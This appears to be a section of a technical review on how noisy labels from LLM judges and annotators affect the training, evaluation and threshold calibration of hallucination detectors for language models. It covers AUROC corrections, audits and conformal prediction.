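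Part of the HALP signal probably reflects the type of question. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% across subject areas, so a probe could do well by recognising the areas with high rates. Kogilathota and colleagues reported an average AUROC across all eight models of 0.87 for all questions together, but 0.80 for questions about attributes such as colour and 0.71 for those about relationships between objects. The average was 0.46 for questions about videos and the order of events, where hallucinations were most common, though these made up under 2% of the data.

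Even probes with a high AUROC raised many false alarms. At the thresholds that best balanced precision and recall, the seven better probes caught 57% to 80% of hallucinations, but only about half of the questions they flagged led to a hallucination. Kogilathota and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and drew the training and test questions from the same six benchmarks. They did not test any probe on a new benchmark or on a model other than its own.

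## How wrong labels affect training and test results

In the HALP experiments, GPT-4 labelled both the answers used to train the probes and the answers used to test them. Wrong labels in the training data can change the detector itself, while wrong labels in the test data change only its measured performance, which can rise or fall.

### Three kinds of label error

Let ρ₁ be the chance that a hallucination gets the label "faithful", and ρ₀ the chance that a faithful output gets the label "hallucination".

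With random flips, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are equal and the same for every output, as when someone reverses a randomly chosen 15% of the labels. With class-dependent flips, the two rates can differ, but each is the same for every output of its class. Chen and colleagues' judge on TRIVIA+ had average rates of about ρ₁ = 0.17 and ρ₀ = 0.29.

Example-dependent errors are more likely on some outputs than on others of the same class. Average error rates such as 0.17 and 0.29 don't show whether the errors are spread evenly. The TRIVIA+ judge had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.71 to 0.72 on source texts of up to 5,000 characters, but 0.62 on longer ones. The judge probably made more mistakes on long texts, although F1 also depends on the share of hallucinations in each group.

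### Why the ideal ranking survives class-dependent flips

As in the discussion of probes, an output gets the label "hallucination" if it is a hallucination that the labeller catches or a faithful output that the labeller wrongly flags. If η is the chance that an output with certain features is a hallucination, the chance of that label is

η_noisy = (1 − ρ₁)η + ρ₀(1 − η) = (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)η + ρ₀

This is a straight line in η. With the judge's average rates, its slope is 0.54, so an η of 0.1 becomes 0.34 and an η of 0.9 becomes 0.78. If ρ₁ + ρ₀ is below 1, the line rises, so ranking outputs by η_noisy gives the same order as ranking them by η. If the sum is 1, the labels contain no information about hallucination. If it is above 1, the order is reversed.

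Ranking outputs by η, the probability that an output is hallucinated given its features, gives the best possible AUROC. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) concludes that a developer can maximise AUROC on noisy labels without knowing the error rates, given enough data and a flexible enough detector.

Wrong labels distort the probabilities a detector reports. A detector that fits the judge's labels perfectly would report 0.35 for an output whose true chance of being a hallucination is (0.35 − 0.29)/0.54, or about 0.11. An output is more likely than not to be a hallucination when η_noisy exceeds (1 − ρ₁ + ρ₀)/2, which is 0.56 for this judge rather than the usual 0.5. The shift can be much larger. If a labeller misses half of all hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of faithful outputs, η_noisy never exceeds 0.5, so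 a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing, even if it ranked the outputs perfectly.

The judge's errors also increase the number of labels needed to measure a difference between groups. Suppose that 20% of the outputs in one group are hallucinations and 40% in another. The judge labels 40% and 51% as hallucinations, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. In the same example, randomly flipping 15% of correct labels multiplies the number needed by about 2.3, flipping 20% by about 3, and flipping 30% by almost 8.

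An experiment with a hallucination detector roughly fits this pattern. In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the token probabilities, token entropies and hidden states of single answers. When they randomly flipped training labels for Llama 3 8B's answers on SQuAD, performance was stable with 5% to 20% of labels flipped and fell more visibly at 30%. The original labels came from an LLM judge, so these flips were added to any errors the judge had already made.

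A simple detector may not reach the ideal ranking even with unlimited data. In 2008, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed that randomly flipped labels can leave a linear classifier close to guessing when it is trained with a standard convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't mean that linear probes on hidden states usually fail this way.

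### Errors that depend on the example

When the error rates vary between outputs, the formula becomes

η_noisy(x) = (1 − ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x))η(x) + ρ₀(x)

Each output now has its own line, so outputs can end up in the wrong order, as with the labeller that flagged most sentences containing a new name.

Unequal treatment of the two classes isn't needed for this to happen. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider errors whose rate f(x) depends on the example but not on its true class. The formula then simplifies to

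η_noisy(x) − 0.5 = (1 − 2f(x))(η(x) − 0.5)

If the label error rate f(x) is always below 0.5, every output stays on the same side of 0.5, so the best yes-or-no decisions are unchanged. The ranking can still change. For example, an output with η = 0.9 and a 40% error rate ends up at 0.58, below an output with η = 0.7 and a 5% error rate (0.68). Class-dependent flips preserve the ranking but can move the threshold.

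The 2016 paper also identifies example-dependent errors that do preserve the ranking. The main requirement is that errors become more common as η approaches 0.5 from either side. The difference between the two error rates must also meet a technical condition, which holds automatically when they are equal. For example, if both error rates are 10% at η = 0.1, 30% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9, the noisy probabilities are 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82.

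Human annotators make more mistakes on answers that are hard to judge. An LLM judge can also be wrong about clear cases, for instance when it shares a misconception with the model that wrote the answer. A detector trained on its labels then learns to treat the misconception as true.

Menon and colleagues tested the milder kind of error, in which most wrong labels fall near the boundary between the classes, on images of the handwritten digits 6 and 7. With 16% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary linear method classified 98.7% of clean test images correctly. With 45% flipped, it classified 69% correctly, while the Isotron, a method designed for such noise, reached 81%. Hallucination labels are likely to be harder to learn from, because the digits were almost perfectly separable and the experiment removed the few images that prevented perfect separation.

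### How wrong test labels change AUROC

For test labels, the useful quantities are the shares of wrong labels within each labelled group. Let a be the share of outputs labelled "hallucination" that are in fact faithful, and b the share of outputs labelled "faithful" that are in fact hallucinations. (In the discussion of probes, a and b were the labeller's flagging rates.)

Measured AUROC is the chance that a random output labelled "hallucination" scores higher than a random output labelled "faithful". Such a pair can arise in four ways:

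| True status of the two outputs | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| hallucination, faithful | (1 − a)(1 − b) | AUROC |
| faithful, hallucination | ab | 1 − AUROC |
| both hallucinations | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| both faithful | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |

Multiplying each share by its chance, adding the results and subtracting 0.5 removes the last two rows and leaves

AUROC_noisy − 0.5 = ((1 − a)(1 − b) − ab)(AUROC − 0.5) = (1 − a − b)(AUROC − 0.5)

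Menon and colleagues proved this in 2015. The table assumes that label errors are independent of the detector score within each true class. The faithful outputs that the labeller wrongly flags must have the same distribution of scores as other faithful outputs, and the hallucinations it misses must have the same distribution as other hallucinations.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 outputs are hallucinations, that 15% of all labels are flipped at random, and that the true AUROC is 0.80. The flips mislabel 45 of the 300 hallucinations as "faithful" and 105 of the 700 faithful outputs as "hallucination". There are now 255 + 105 = 360 outputs labeled "hallucination", and the fraction of these labels that are wrong is a = 105/360 = 0.29. The other 595 + 45 = 640 outputs are labeled "faithful", and the fraction of these labels that are wrong is b = 45/640 = 0.07. The measured AUROC is 0.5 + (1 − a −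 b) × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.30, or about 0.69.

The rarer hallucinations are, the more the same error rate lowers the measured value:

| Share of hallucinations | a | b | Measured AUROC (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.57 |

When 5% of outputs are hallucinations, most of the outputs labelled "hallucination" are faithful. True AUROC does not depend on the share of hallucinations, but AUROC measured with wrong labels does, so the same detector can look much worse on a dataset with fewer hallucinations.

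*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler formula for the measured AUROC when labels are flipped at random with probability p: true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p. It matches the general formula only when half the outputs are hallucinations. For 15% flips and a true AUROC of 0.80, it gives 0.71 regardless of the share of hallucinations.

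Errors of this kind move every detector's measured score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the better detector still scores higher on average, but by a smaller margin. In the example with 30% hallucinations, a true difference of 0.05 between two detectors appears as 0.03, which takes more test answers to distinguish from chance. Even a perfect detector would score only about 0.82.

### When label errors follow the score

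*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that a detector gets credit for agreeing with the labeller's mistakes when those mistakes are not independent of its scores. This happens if the labeller tends to flag faithful outputs that have high scores or miss hallucinations that have low ones. In one of the paper's examples, rare words in an answer raise the model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference answer, so a word-overlap rule is more likely to mark a correct answer as wrong.

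Label errors that depend on the detector's scores can distort AUROC more than random errors do. Suppose the same 1,000 outputs include 45 missed hallucinations and 105 wrongly flagged faithful outputs, the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and the true AUROC is 0.80. If the errors fall on the lowest-scoring hallucinations and the highest-scoring faithful outputs, the measured AUROC is about 0.97. If they fall on the highest-scoring hallucinations and the lowest-scoring faithful outputs, it is about 0.48. Real errors are unlikely to be this extreme, but the labeller's error rates are identical in both cases, so knowing how often a judge is wrong isn't enough to correct a measured AUROC.

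Wrong labels distort some detectors' scores more than others', so they can also change how the detectors rank. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how far a researcher could exploit this by choosing the labelling rule that most favours one method. Perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases under the average of several LLM judges, and in 44% under the rule that favoured it most. For the lowest token probability, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%.

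Exact-match grading, which checks whether the model picked the right option or number, leaves few opportunities for labeling errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes one that remains. A grader that cannot match a response to any of the options counts it as wrong. If this happens more often with long responses, a detection score that depends on length will look more accurate than it is.

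HaluNet's labels and scores are linked more directly, because both came from the model that wrote the answers. That model labeled its own answers by majority vote over three rounds, and the detector used its hidden states and probabilities. Against these labels, HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.839 on SQuAD and 0.893 on TriviaQA with Llama 3 8B when the questions came with supporting text. Because of this link, Tong and colleagues also had people label 300 answers, on which the AUROC was 0.874.

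The result on the 300 human-labelled answers is good evidence that HaluNet detects real errors, but it doesn't show how much the judge's labels distorted the main results. About 47% of these answers were wrong, compared with 9% to 17% in the main tests with supporting text. The result also has a standard error of about 0.02.

### TRIVIA+ and its four sets of noisy labels

Researchers can use TRIVIA+, released in May 2026, to compare kinds of label error on the same answers. Chen and colleagues took questions and source texts from five existing datasets and collected answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model with more than 150 billion parameters.

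Annotators marked each sentence of an answer as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, where "supplementary" covers remarks that make no claim relevant to the question. Choosing the right label can take close attention. In one example from their guidelines, an answer says that the American water polo team scored on three of its five extra-player shots, but the source text breaks off after "scoring on 3". The right label is "not mentioned" because the source doesn't give the number five.

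For items that three people labelled independently, agreement was 0.46 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The dataset comes with four noisy alternatives to these labels:

- Weak supervision uses the verdicts of an LLM judge.
- Dissenting worker picks an annotator at random and restores all of that person's labels that the majority overruled, adding more annotators until the noise reaches the chosen level.
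- Dissenting label restores overruled labels at random, whoever gave them.
- Random flip reverses labels by lot.

The first three produce example-dependent errors, because judges and annotators are more likely to disagree with the majority on some answers than on others. Chen and colleagues state a noise level of 15% for all four, but their judge was 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of its labels were wrong. Unless the judge was much more accurate on the training answers, the experiments compare its labels with label sets that contain far fewer errors.

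### Testing against a judge's labels

The table gives F1 and accuracy for four detectors on the TRIVIA+ test set, first with the human labels and then with each noisy set. The few-shot judge uses the basic judge prompt plus three examples that the basic judge got wrong. An automatic tool rewrote that prompt for the optimised judge. SelfCheckGPT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the fine-tuned detector is Mistral 7B, trained here on human labels.

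| Test labels | Few-shot judge | Optimised judge | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.692, 73.8% | 0.670, 71.8% | 0.675, 75.7% | 0.663, 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.929, 93.0% | 0.912, 91.3% | 0.763, 74.7% | 0.708, 68.5% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.682, 71.6% | 0.664, 69.9% | 0.678, 71.0% | 0.664, 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 0.636, 68.4% | 0.622, 67.0% | 0.644, 69.2% | 0.612, 66.5% |
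| Random flip | 0.613, 65.6% | 0.607, 64.8% | 0.611, 57.8% | 0.620, 60.5% |

The few-shot judge's F1 rises from 0.692 to 0.929 when a judge supplies the test labels. Those labels evidently came from the same model with almost the same prompt, so the few-shot judge and the labels share most of their mistakes. They agreed on 93% of answers, compared with the roughly 63% expected if their errors had been independent given the true class.

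The higher F1 scores of the other two detectors, SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned detector, are misleading. The judge labels about 48% of answers as hallucinations, while people labelled 35%. This difference alone raises F1, because flagging every answer would score 0.65 against the judge's labels and 0.52 against the human ones. SelfCheckGPT's accuracy falls by one point and the fine-tuned detector's by four, so only the two judges clearly benefit from the labels.

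Randomly flipping labels lowers measured accuracy about as much as expected. With 15% of labels reversed, the few-shot judge's accuracy should drop from 73.8% to 0.85 × 73.8 + 0.15 × 26.2, or about 67%, and the measured value was 65.6%. Using labels from dissenting workers had a small effect on F1, which fell by 0.03 to 0.06 for every detector in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest that workers disagree on hard answers, where detectors make errors in both directions, so the gains and losses cancel out. But that would not explain why F1 fell for every detector.

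### Training on noisy labels

The other experiment used human test labels and varied only the training labels. The table shows the results for the fine-tuned Mistral detector.

| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.643 | 70.1% |
| Dissenting worker | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting label | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flip | 0.631 | 73.2% |

Every noisy set lowered F1 by 0.020 to 0.032. The few-shot judge's F1 hardly changed, staying between 0.685 and 0.692, because it uses only three labelled examples.

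According to the paper's introduction, example-dependent noise significantly harms detection, unlike random noise, but the discussion of this experiment reports no significant difference between the two. The table supports the discussion. Random flips led to the lowest F1 but the highest accuracy, and the four F1 values lie within 0.012 of one another. Even with 1,000 test answers, a single F1 value would have a standard error of about 0.02, although comparisons on the same answers are somewhat more precise.

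The judge's labels had the most errors but, surprisingly, lowered F1 the least. This may be because a judge makes similar decisions on similar answers, so its labels are easier to learn than labels with scattered errors. A detector that learned them would approach the judge's own F1 of 0.694, which is higher than the fine-tuned detector's F1 with human labels.

Chen and colleagues also chose each threshold to maximise F1 on the test set, which makes the scores somewhat too high. This also hides one of the main effects of class-dependent noise, a misplaced threshold, because choosing a new one with clean test labels corrects it. Real users have no such labels, so they could lose more performance from noisy training. The results do not show whether example-dependent errors are worse than random ones for hallucination detectors. Testing this would require equal noise levels, several training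 runs and a measure of ranking such as AUROC.

### Correcting a hallucination rate with an audit

A small audit, in which people check a sample of the judge's labels, can provide estimates of ρ₁ and ρ₀. Solving the earlier equation for the true share of hallucinations gives

true share = (share flagged by the judge − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

For the TRIVIA+ judge, the correction gives (0.48 − 0.29)/0.54, or about 0.35. Epidemiologists have used it for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the audit.

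One test of the method used Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a tenth of the human votes served as the audit. The correction brought the average error in six models' win rates close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. But these intervals were 0.18 to 0.27 wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

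The paper gives an example in which about 200 audited answers produce an interval narrower than 0.1, but the estimated accuracy there is zero, so the interval extends only upward. With the same error rates of 10% and 30% but half the answers judged correct, the formula gives a width of about 0.21 for 200 audited answers. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 would take almost 900 audited answers.

People could instead label a random sample and ignore the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that when a judge has the same error rate on both classes, the correction can be more precise than human labels alone only if that rate is below about 15%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. With the TRIVIA+ judge's error rates, the corrected hallucination rate would have almost three times the variance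 of an estimate from the same number of human labels alone.

The correction works even if the audit contains a different share of hallucinations than the test data, so a developer can deliberately include more of them in the audit. But the judge's error rates must be the same on both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this requirement is a particular problem when comparing models, since a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Auditing each model separately avoids the problem but multiplies the human work.

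### Correcting AUROC and error rates

For AUROC, the audit has to estimate a and b. The simplest design is to check 100 outputs that the judge labelled "hallucination" and 100 that it labelled "faithful". In the earlier example, this would find about 29 and 7 wrong labels, and the corrected AUROC would be

0.5 + (0.69 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.29 − 0.07) ≈ 0.80

Sampling error in the audit alone gives the corrected AUROC a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.86. The correction also assumes independent errors, so in a case like the few-shot judge, where shared mistakes had already inflated the result, it would inflate the result further. A direct AUROC on 200 randomly chosen, human-labelled outputs doesn't require this assumption, and its interval would be only slightly wider, at about 0.73 to 0.87. If the two estimates clearly disagree, the judge's errors probably depend on the score.

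The same estimates of a and b can correct the true and false positive rates at a given threshold:

true positive rate = ((1 − b) × measured TPR − a × measured FPR)/(1 − a − b)

false positive rate = ((1 − a) × measured FPR − b × measured TPR)/(1 − a − b)

In the example, a detector that catches 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of faithful outputs would appear to catch 55% and wrongly flag 24%. The two formulas recover the original rates.

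Menon and colleagues describe a way to estimate label error rates without an audit. If the data include some outputs that are certainly faithful and others that are certainly hallucinations, η_noisy ranges from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₁. Predicted probabilities ranging from 0.29 to 0.83 would therefore suggest ρ₀ = 0.29 and ρ₁ = 0.17, the error rates of the TRIVIA+ judge. Most hallucination detectors separate the classes too poorly for this method to be reliable, and a detector that is unsure about clear cases would make the labels look noisier than they are.

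### More judges and cleaner training labels

Using several judges reduces errors that they do not share. If three judges are each wrong on 25% of answers, independently of one another, their majority vote is wrong on about 16%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong on 25%. Running one judge three times, as in HaluNet, reduces only the errors that vary between runs.

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose computing a detector's AUROC separately against the labels from each of several judges, then averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Averaging makes comparisons more stable, but the average is still biased if all the judges share a weakness.

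Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task. In their own check, on 450 answers with four human labels each, LLM judges agreed with people more closely than word-overlap rules did.

A developer can also look for training labels that are probably wrong and drop or correct them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) describes methods that score each example by how likely its label is to be wrong. An audit can also help to tune such a method by providing a small set of examples with both noisy and corrected labels.

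Other methods keep the doubtful labels but limit their influence, as the loss function in IRIS does. In *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025), replacing ordinary cross-entropy with a reversed version improved results by one to two percentage points on three text classification tasks with 20% or 40% label noise, though none of the tasks was hallucination detection. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of text classifiers by Dawei Zhu and colleagues, who found that methods for handling noise did not always help with errors from weak supervision and sometimes made results worse.

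## Setting an alarm threshold with contaminated calibration data

CES kept almost the same AUROC when Villani and colleagues contaminated half of its reference set, but an alarm threshold can shift even when the scores rank outputs equally well. Developers usually set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration scores, and contamination moves that quantile. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with guaranteed error rates, helps to work out how far the threshold moves and which kind of error becomes more common.

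### Quantiles and conformal p-values

Suppose a developer has scores for 999 faithful outputs and wants to flag at most 5% of future faithful outputs. The 950th lowest score is a suitable threshold, with 49 reference scores above it. A conformal p-value applies the same rule to each new output. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) computes it from detector scores, using the same formula that subset scanning applies to single units of a hidden state. If 49 of the 999 reference scores are at least as high as the new one, p is (1 + 49)/(1 + 999), or 0.05. The system flags every output with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

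The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the reference scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. A new faithful output then has the same chance of taking any of the 1,000 ranks, so it lands in the top 50 with 5% probability. This is true of any score, however poor, including random numbers, but random numbers would catch only 5% of hallucinations.

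The 5% false positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With a given set of 999 outputs, the actual rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%, and with 99 outputs between about 1.7% and 10%. It is also an average over kinds of question, so a detector could flag 2% of faithful answers about history and 8% of those about chemistry. The lowest possible p-value with n reference outputs is 1/(n + 1), so with 18 outputs it is 0.053 and the system could never flag anything at the 5% level.

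### Limiting false alarms or guaranteeing recall

Calibrating on faithful outputs limits false alarms, and contamination then means that some of the supposedly faithful outputs are hallucinations. To guarantee recall (the true positive rate) instead, a developer calibrates on hallucinations. With 999 of them and a recall target of 90%, the threshold is the 100th lowest score, since a new hallucination has a 10% chance of scoring below it. This calibration set is contaminated if it includes faithful outputs mislabeled as hallucinations.

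Suppose that faithful scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that hallucinated scores have mean 1.5 and the same variance. AUROC is then about 0.86. If a share γ of the reference set is hallucinated, the threshold t for a 5% false-alarm target solves

(1 − γ) × P(faithful score > t) + γ × P(hallucinated score > t) = 0.05

| Hallucinations in the faithful set | Threshold | False alarms | Recall |
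|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.64 | 5.0% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.84 | 3.3% | 37% |
| 10% | 2.02 | 2.2% | 30% |
| 20% | 2.31 | 1.0% | 21% |

At 20% contamination, hallucinations account for more than four fifths of the reference scores above the threshold. They take up most of the 5% that the developer meant to allow for faithful outputs, so the threshold has to rise.

With a 90% recall target, faithful outputs in the calibration set pull the threshold down:

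| Faithful outputs in the hallucinated set | Threshold | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 | 90% | 41% |
| 5% | 0.08 | 92% | 47% |
| 10% | −0.07 | 94% | 53% |
| 20% | −0.34 | 97% | 63% |

In both tables the guaranteed error stays within its limit while the other error grows, so the damage is easy to overlook. A developer who monitors only false alarms would see them fall from 5% to 1% and might conclude that the detector had improved, even though the share of hallucinations it missed had risen from 56% to 79%. AUROC would not reveal the problem either, because it is 0.86 in every row.

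### When the guaranteed limit fails

The limit holds in these examples because hallucinations tend to score higher than faithful outputs. Bashari and colleagues prove a general bound for a reference set with n₀ faithful outputs and n₁ hallucinations:

false positive rate ≤ α − (n₁ / (n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F₁)

Here α is the target and F₁ is the expected share of the hallucinations in the calibration data that score at or below the threshold. With 800 faithful outputs, 200 hallucinations and an F₁ of 0.79, the bound is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.16, or about 1%, which matches the example.

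The bound exceeds the target only if F₁ is greater than 0.95. This can happen when a judge misses mainly confident errors, which have low scores. Even if all 200 hallucinations scored below the threshold, the bound would be only 6.25%. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also finds that label errors can shift the result in either direction for classifiers with many classes. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives conditions under which the guarantee still holds.

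Losing faithful outputs from the reference set is more dangerous. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects the 5% of faithful outputs with the highest scores, perhaps because of their unusual wording. A threshold set to flag 5% of the remaining outputs would also flag all outputs like the rejected ones, giving a false positive rate of 9.75%.

Deleting suspicious outputs without checking them has the same effect. In the example with 200 hallucinations among 1,000 reference outputs, deleting the 200 highest-scoring outputs would lower the threshold to about 1.10 and raise the false alarm rate to 14%. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person check the highest-scoring outputs and delete only the confirmed hallucinations. If the person checks 50 outputs, about 42 are hallucinations, and deleting them lowers the threshold from 2.31 to 1.92. This raises recall from 21% to 34% and keeps the false alarm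 rate below 3%. The proof that this procedure is approximately valid assumes that the person checks at most α(n + 1) outputs, which is 50 here.

In tests on six image datasets with a 1% false-alarm target and 5% contamination, the uncorrected threshold flagged 0.4% of normal images. Deleting the highest scores without checking them raised this to 3.6%. Checking the top 50 gave 0.8% and detected 1.79 times as many outliers as the uncorrected threshold, close to the 1.96 times achieved with a clean reference set. Using the same 50 labels to build a small clean reference set detected no outliers, because its lowest possible p-value was about 2%, above the 1% target. If a detector ranks hallucinations poorly, fewer of the 50 checked outputs would be hallucinations, so the gain would be smaller.

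The bound assumes a fixed score and calibration data that contain clean examples of whatever the system will judge. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) shows what can happen when calibration data are contaminated in a different problem, detecting attempts to copy a language model by sending it many queries. The detector compares windows of 1,500 queries with a pool of past queries, and sets its threshold by comparing samples of that pool with one another. When attack queries made up 5% of the pool, the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%, and at 10% it reached 93.9%. Clean windows no longer resembled the pool, but samples of the pool still resembled one another, so the threshold stayed low. At 10% contamination, the detector also missed every window in which 10% of the queries were attacks, because those windows matched the pool.

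A hallucination detector based on Mahalanobis distance also builds its score from a reference set. Fitting the distance on one part of the data and setting the threshold on another keeps the score fixed, so the bound applies again. This split does not undo masking, which can leave hallucinations with low scores.

### Several scores and one false-alarm limit

Conformal p-values put all scores on the same scale, which makes them easy to combine. Flagging an output whenever any of four p-values is at most 0.10 would not work, because the false positive rate could reach 40%. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, sort the K p-values from lowest to highest and flag a question if, for some j, the j-th lowest is at most

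(α / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)) × (j / K)

The sum in the denominator allows for dependence between the scores, which all come from the same answers. The full formula also divides by 1 + ε, a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. Without that margin, four scores and a 10% target give limits of 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.015, 0.020, 0.20 and 0.40 lead to a flag because the second is below its limit of 0.024, even though the first is above its limit of 0.012.

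Li, Magesh and Veeravalli combined two versions of semantic entropy with lexical similarity (word overlap between answers) and a spectral score based on the eigenvalues of a network of similar answers. They drew 20 answers per question from four open-weight models, including Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. An answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference was above 0.3, and a question counted as faithful if at least 18 of the 20 answers were correct. The calibration set was a random sample of 1,000 faithful questions. The table gives the range of recall across the four models, in per cent, at a false positive rate of 10%.

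| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57 | 76–87 |
| Semantic entropy, other clustering | 56–71 | 78–90 |
| Lexical similarity | 40–73 | 30–57 |
| Spectral score | 61–68 | 85–89 |
| Combination | 57–71 | 82–91 |

Combining the scores mainly protects against choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity was the best single score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA. The combination had the highest AUROC in six of the eight cases. It had the highest recall in only three, but its recall was close to the highest in the other five.

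The labelling rule makes the task easier than ordinary hallucination detection because the four scores measure the same disagreement among answers that determines the label. For example, a question counts as hallucinated if the model gives 15 correct answers and 5 different wrong ones. Lexical similarity also uses the same overlap formula as the labels, so some of its errors may match errors in the labels.

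Labeling answers by word overlap can also contaminate the calibration set. "Battle of Hastings" shares two of three words with "Battle of Waterloo", enough to count as correct. If a model repeats this error 20 times, its uncertainty score is low, and the calibration set gains the kind of hallucination that can push false alarms slightly above the limit. The rule makes the opposite mistake when a model gives the right one-word answer in a twelve-word sentence, because the overlap is only about 0.15. If wordy answers also have higher uncertainty scores, excluding them lowers the threshold and produces more false alarms.

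The experiments do not test the guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli chose the multiplier in the formula empirically to meet the 10% limit, and 1,000 questions were too few for their theorem to give a strong guarantee. When they used 3,000 calibration questions from both datasets together, recall rose slightly in most cases but fell from 82% to 78% for Mistral on TriviaQA. Mixing the datasets also means that the guarantee's 10% limit applies to the mixture and not to either dataset alone.

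### The price of high recall

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested detectors that compare an answer with its source text, calibrating them on hallucinations with a target recall of 95%. The score averaged three quantities: the distance between the embeddings of the answer and the source, the lack of entailment according to a natural language inference model, and the share of answer words with no close match in the source.

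| Dataset | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with swapped answers | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | 94.5% | 88% |
| HaluEval | 94.5% | 100% |

The recall guarantee held on every dataset, but it was useful only on Natural Questions, where the "hallucinations" were answers to other questions. On HaluEval, the threshold flagged every faithful answer and still missed about one hallucination in twenty. Flagging 95% of answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations with slightly fewer false alarms. Even with the recall target lowered to 80%, the threshold flagged 90% of faithful answers.

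Sinha calls the last three datasets real hallucinations, which is true of RAGTruth and WikiBio but not of HaluEval, whose errors were produced on request. The WikiBio result is imprecise because only about 8% of its 238 texts were faithful, so the 50% was computed from at most 19 texts. RAGTruth is therefore the best evidence that the method fails on natural errors. False alarm rates on RAGTruth were similar for answers by OpenAI models (89%), Llama 2 (86%) and Mistral (88%).

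Even a fairly good detector raises many false alarms at 95% recall. In the normal example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.86 would flag 56% of faithful outputs, and reducing that to 7% at the same recall would take an AUROC of about 0.99. Sinha compares the embedding scores with GPT-4o-mini as a judge, which had 7% false alarms on HaluEval but only 67% recall. At about the same recall, the embedding score had an estimated 78% false alarms, so the judge was clearly better. But the judge missed the 95% target, and its false alarm rate at that recall is unknown. An ensemble of language inference models had 57% false alarms at 93% recall, which suggests that comparing texts for meaning is more promising than the embedding results imply. The guarantee covers only recall for one score on one kind of data, so it doesn't show that every embedding-based detector will fail.

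### A changed mix of questions

A threshold can also miss its target when all the calibration labels are correct. Suppose hallucinated scores average 1.5 on trivia questions and 0.5 on mathematics, with a variance of 1 in both. Calibrating for 90% recall on an even mix gives a threshold of about −0.44, which catches 97% of hallucinations on trivia but only 83% on mathematics. If users later ask four mathematics questions for every trivia question, and hallucinations occur in the same ratio, recall drops to 86%.

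In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) call it a subpopulation shift when the kinds of question stay the same but their proportions change. When the calibration data have topic labels, a classifier can estimate the probability that a new question belongs to each topic. The method weights the calibration scores by these probabilities before taking the quantile. A question that is certainly about mathematics then gets the mathematics threshold. They prove that the guarantee holds if the classifier's probabilities are accurate enough on average.

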